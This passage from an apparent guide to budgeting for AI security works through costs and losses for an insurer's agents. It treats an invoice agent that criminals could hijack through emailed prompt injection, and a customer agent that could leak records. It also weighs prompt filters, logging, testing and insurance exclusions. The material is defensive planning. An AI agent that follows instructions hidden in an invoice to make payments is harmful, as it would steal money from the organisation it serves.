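### Existing tools, staff time and new products

Changing a tool the organisation already owns usually takes only a few days' work. For example, the insurer's payment system can already hold payments to unapproved accounts, but nobody has switched that feature on. Many organisations are probably in a similar position. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control*, reports a survey by the security company DNSFilter in which 61.5 per cent of respondents could not say that all their security tools were properly configured, and 61.8 per cent could not say that somebody was monitoring every tool. Buying another product would give these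 organisations even more to configure and monitor.

Staff time comes next because alerts, playbooks and tests all depend on it. New products come last because they need configuration and staff time as well as a subscription. The insurer would have to buy a product earlier if, for example, none of the software it owned could record its agent's tool calls.

### Narrowing, delaying or withdrawing a system

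A blue team seldom has the authority to withdraw a business system, so the budget owner may have to suggest doing so. Suppose the invoice agent (System C) saves 40 minutes of staff time on each of 3,000 invoices a year. At $60 an hour, that saves $120,000 a year. The blue team expects a criminal to hijack the agent about once in five years, at an average cost of $2 million if nothing limits what the agent can pay. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, so the insurer would be better off without the agent.

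Payment caps and narrower permissions reduce the average cost of a hijacking to $200,000, mostly for the investigation and any leaked bank details, and the expected annual loss to $40,000. After paying $60,000 for the changes, the insurer is $20,000 better off in the first year than without System C. If the agent saved only $80,000 of staff time, the insurer would lose $20,000 that year, and withdrawing the agent would be a reasonable choice.

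Delay is easier to justify. If the changes take six weeks, the insurer can switch System C off until they are ready and pay invoices by hand. This would cost about $14,000 in staff time and avoid about $46,000 of expected loss.

The insurer could also remove System B's access to customer records. This would avoid most of the remaining $200,000 of expected loss, but customers would have to phone about their own policies. The head of customer service would need to estimate the cost of those calls before the insurer could compare it with the loss avoided.

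### A $300,000 budget

The insurer's budget owner has $300,000 for the coming year and five proposals. The figures describe the insurer before it limited System C.

| Measure | Cost | Yearly loss avoided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | $60,000 | $360,000 | +$300,000 |
| Logging | $90,000 | $70,000 | −$20,000 |
| Playbooks and exercises | $30,000 | $110,000, but only if logging exists | +$80,000 |
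| Model signing | $40,000 | $60,000 | +$20,000 |
| Commercial prompt filter | $150,000 | $120,000 (range $40,000 to $250,000) | −$30,000 |

The $360,000 is the drop in System C's expected loss, from $400,000 to $40,000, assuming the insurer will run the agent either way.

Logging on its own costs $20,000 more than it saves. But responders cannot follow a playbook without a record of what the agent did, so the playbooks save nothing unless logging is funded too. Together, logging and playbooks cost $120,000 and save $180,000.

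Adding logging to permissions, playbooks and signing raises the cost from $130,000 to $220,000 and the loss avoided from $420,000 to $600,000, so the extra $90,000 avoids a further $180,000. A budget owner who judged each line separately would reject logging and approve the other three, which would waste the $30,000 for playbooks.

Measures that depend on each other should therefore go into one proposal. The budget owner should still check what happens if each part is removed, because a strong measure can hide a weak one. Permissions and the filter together cost $210,000 and avoid $480,000, which looks like a good purchase. But removing the filter would save the insurer $150,000 and reduce the amount avoided by only $120,000.

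### How overlap lowers the total

The blue team estimated each saving as if the insurer would adopt no other measure, apart from the link between playbooks and logging, so adding up the savings counts some losses twice. Noticing sooner that somebody has hijacked System C accounts for $20,000 of the $70,000 saving from logging, and stopping the agent sooner accounts for $30,000 of the $110,000 saving from playbooks. Permissions already remove 90 per cent of System C's expected loss, so these two parts shrink to $2,000 and $3,000.

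The filter's expected savings fall further, from $120,000 a year to $48,000. The blue team expected it to stop a fifth of the losses from prompt injection, which were $400,000 a year for System C and $200,000 for System B. Once permissions have reduced System C's losses to $40,000, the total is $240,000.

| Measure | Loss avoided, estimated separately | Loss avoided once permissions are in place |
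|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Logging | $70,000 | $52,000 |
| Playbooks and exercises | $110,000 | $83,000 |
| Model signing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total for these four | $600,000 | $555,000 |
| Commercial prompt filter | $120,000 | $48,000 |

The four measures still avoid far more in losses than the $220,000 they cost. But logging and playbooks now avoid $135,000 for $120,000, a margin that could disappear if the estimates are slightly wrong. The insurer should fund them anyway, because without logs it could not work out in time what a system had disclosed, and would miss its reporting deadlines.

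The order of the calculation affects the credit each measure gets, but not the total. If the team counted the filter first, it would get the full $120,000 and permissions would get $288,000. Together they would avoid $408,000 either way, which is $72,000 less than the sum of the separate estimates. It makes sense to count the measure with the best return first, since the insurer will buy that one in any case.

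### What would change the decision on the filter

The range for the filter, $40,000 to $250,000, means stopping between 7 and 42 per cent of the original losses from prompt injection. At a price of $150,000, the filter would have paid for itself by stopping 25 per cent of those losses. With permissions in place, it would have to stop 63 per cent of the remaining losses, well above the team's most optimistic estimate. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the best of four filters stopped 29 per cent of adaptive attacks, though most criminals who email an insurer will be less skilled than the attackers in those tests.

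A test could change the decision. The testers would attack copies of Systems B and C that already have the new permissions, first with the filter off and then with it on. If the filter prevented well over 63 per cent of the harm, including harm caused by testers who adapt to it, the insurer should ask for more money to buy it.

New information about the risk or the price could also change the decision. If the filter stops a fifth of losses, it is worth $150,000 only when the remaining losses exceed $750,000 a year. Losses might reach that level if the insurer gave System B new powers, such as changing policies or paying claims. The supplier could also offer the filter for less than $48,000, which would fit within the $80,000 left in the budget.

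### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance pays for some losses but does not prevent them. Because premiums exceed expected payouts, a policy makes the most sense for rare losses that the company could not absorb, such as the $20 million breach in the estimate for System B.

Insurance cover for AI has become less certain this year. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for the industry (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading to errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most clients have not checked their cover.

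Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policy wording does not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether a cyber policy, a professional policy or neither should pay. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest, but brokers are giving similar warnings.

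An exclusion that insurers may use does not appear in every policy, so the budget owner has to check the company's own. General liability is less relevant to this insurer than cyber and crime cover, because its main scenarios are data theft and payment fraud. It should ask its broker for written answers to questions such as these:

- Does the cyber policy pay if nobody broke in, and System B disclosed the records in reply to a customer's message?
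- Does the crime policy pay if System C sent the money using its own valid permissions?
- Which controls must be in place, and what happens if one of them was switched off?

The $5 million of cover quoted at $60,000 a year would fit within the remaining $80,000. If the broker confirms in writing that the policy applies to the System B scenario, it would probably be a better purchase than the filter. Without that confirmation, the insurer should value the policy at nothing for this scenario.

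### The case for and against dedicated products

Specialised AI security products were the least common way to protect AI in the survey by Zeltser and Yu, but there are good reasons to consider them. Ordinary tools often cannot read prompts or identify which agent made a request, and a small blue team may not have time to build something that can. A supplier that sees attacks on many customers can also update its product faster than one insurer could update its rules.

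A March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders by the consulting firm BCG offers some evidence in their favour. Fewer than 20 per cent had adopted prompt injection detection, monitoring for unapproved AI tools, or governance of non-human identities, and only 23 per cent monitored or logged their agents. Companies that had adopted more of these controls were far less likely to report significant harm from attacks on AI or from data leaking into AI tools.

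That is a correlation, and companies with more controls may also have larger security teams and better basic security. But companies that monitor more should, if anything, notice more incidents, which makes the result a little more convincing. BCG counts controls, which a company can often build from tools it already owns, so the result is stronger evidence for agent logging than for buying a logging product.

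The arguments against buying early are stronger for this insurer. Payment caps limit the damage from attacks that a filter misses, and they need no new product. A new product may need access to prompts, customer data and keys, so a break-in at the supplier could expose all of them. In March, a compromised scanner helped attackers get into LiteLLM.

The market is also likely to change within a year. BCG found that most security chiefs had already cut the number of suppliers they use in 18 of 24 product categories, and it expects mid-sized suppliers to struggle. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports a warning from IANS researchers that suppliers are racing to profit from AI hype. In a separate report, IANS (2026) concluded that organisational readiness, not additional controls, builds security chiefs' confidence in AI. Confidence is a poor measure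 of protection, but a company will get little from a product it is not ready to run.

The insurer should buy a dedicated product when a test has found a gap that its existing tools cannot close and somebody has time to run the product. A one-year contract is safer than a three-year one, even at a higher price.

### What other companies are spending

IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 500 US security executives for their 2026 budget report. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55 per cent had flat or reduced budgets and that median budget growth was zero. AI was the most popular use of new money, named by 69 per cent, followed by automating security operations at 51 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

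Average spending still rose by 5 per cent, according to *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026), even though the median organisation's budget did not change. The average rose because 45 per cent of organisations increased their budgets, some of them by a lot.

By contrast, Chris Schueler, who runs the security services company Cyderes, spent three months asking every security chief he met what budget they had received to secure AI. He says "not one" reported any extra money (Alspach, 2026, *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI*).

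Both accounts can be true because they concern different spending. Lagonsin describes the category that 69 per cent chose as "AI for security", meaning AI tools that help a blue team. Schueler asked about money to protect the company's own AI systems. A security chief who had spent $200,000 on an AI tool for sorting alerts would belong to the 69 per cent and could still truthfully tell Schueler that there was no new money for securing AI.

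Schueler's evidence is also weak because he did not say how many security chiefs he asked, and his company sells the services they would buy. At least some large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on a related problem, monitoring how employees use AI, according to Holmes in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*. Still, 58 per cent of respondents in the research firm ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) called their security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. Gary Brickhouse, security chief at GuidePoint Security, expects more money in 2027, once companies know how they will use AI, according to Alspach (2026) in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*.

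The insurer should budget separately for using AI in defence and for protecting AI, so that an alert-sorting tool does not use up the money meant for System C. Such a tool also needs its own business case. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) simulated the costs and savings of using language models in security operations and found that most set-ups lost money. Only highly accurate hosted models with low set-up costs were profitable. When a company ran its own models, the graphics processors cost more than the models saved at typical alert volumes.

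Schueler suggests reserving part of every major AI investment for controls. This would make the department that benefits from a system pay to protect it. But a fixed percentage would be a poor way to set the amount, because an agent that is cheap to build can have access to a bank account with a lot of money in it.

### A ranking of priorities for the whole field

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Gekker and colleagues, is another list that a budget owner may see quoted. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added more and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others scored the effort it would take, and the researchers counted the groups already working on it. They then calculated:

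Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Rank | Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| 2 | Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Incident response frameworks and playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
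| 5 | Threat models for AI that attacks the systems hosting it | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| 6 | Sharing of information and incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| 7 | AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| 8 | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society | 13.18 | 0.53 |
| 9 | A standard set of terms | 15.20 | 0.51 |
| 10 | Government background checks for sensitive private staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |

Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies scored 1.74, which would have put them second on this list. The researchers left them out because they already appeared among the ten most important projects.

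The importance figures exceed 5 because the researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This gives the highest score great weight. If ten experts all gave a project 4, its importance would be 10, but if three of them gave it 5 instead, it would be 37. With so few experts, a project could move several places in the ranking if one or two of them changed their minds.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, assessments and audits, and two of them are founders and shareholders. Irregular's staff also helped design the method. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses these interests, and independent reviewers read the disclosure before they assessed the work. The interests are still a reason for caution about the high scores for red teaming and audits.

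This kind of ranking is meant for people deciding which projects would help the field as a whole, so even a perfect one would not determine what the insurer should buy. Few insurers, for example, need to fund a standard set of terms. "Cost" in the ranking means effort and difficulty of coordination, so none of the scores can be compared with a price.

The formula also lowers a project's score when many groups already work on it. That makes sense for a charity or government looking for neglected work, but a company benefits when others have already developed and tested a measure. Permission frameworks for agents scored 46.00 for importance but only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The insurer only has to set permissions for one agent, not invent a framework, and doing so is the best purchase in its budget.

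### The insurer's funding request

A request should fit on one page and give the budget owner something definite to approve or refuse. The insurer's might read as follows.

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve $220,000 for the next 12 months and hold the remaining $80,000 until the broker has answered and the first tests are complete |
| Main risk | A criminal hijacks System C by email and takes money, about once in five years, at an average cost of $2 million |
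| Measures | Agent permissions, $60,000; logging, $90,000; playbooks and exercises, $30,000; model signing, $40,000 |
| Loss avoided | About $555,000 a year, after allowing for overlap |
| Weakest estimates | The chance of a hijacking is a judgement, but permissions pay for themselves even if it happens only once in 30 years. Logging and playbooks barely cover their cost, but the insurer needs the logs to meet reporting deadlines. |
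| Alternatives | Withdraw System C and lose $120,000 a year of staff time; buy a filter for $150,000 and avoid about $48,000 |
| Until the work is done | System C stays off, and staff pay invoices by hand for about six weeks |
| Owners | The head of accounts payable accepts the remaining risk from System C, and the head of the blue team is responsible for delivery |
| Evidence of success | The payment system holds a test invoice with hidden instructions, and staff stop the agent within 30 minutes of an alert in a live exercise |

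The budget owner can test the request with a few questions:

- **Where did the chance of an incident come from, and would the answer change if it were a quarter as likely?** At a 5 per cent yearly chance, permissions would still avoid $90,000 for $60,000.
- **How much would this measure save if we had already paid for the others?** A team that can answer only for each measure separately has probably counted some losses twice.
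- **Could a tool we already own do this?** The answer should name the tool and explain what it cannot do.
- **Who will run it, and what will they stop doing?** If nobody has time to read another set of alerts, a new detector will save very little.
- **Who tested it, and could the attackers adapt?** The supplier's own demonstration is weak evidence.
- **What will it cost next year?** Much of the $60,000 for permissions pays for one-off development work, while the filter's subscription would come due again.
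- **What happens if I say no?** For System C, the answer should be that the agent stays switched off. If the blue team would let it run without limits, the budget owner should ask who has agreed to accept an expected loss of $400,000 a year.
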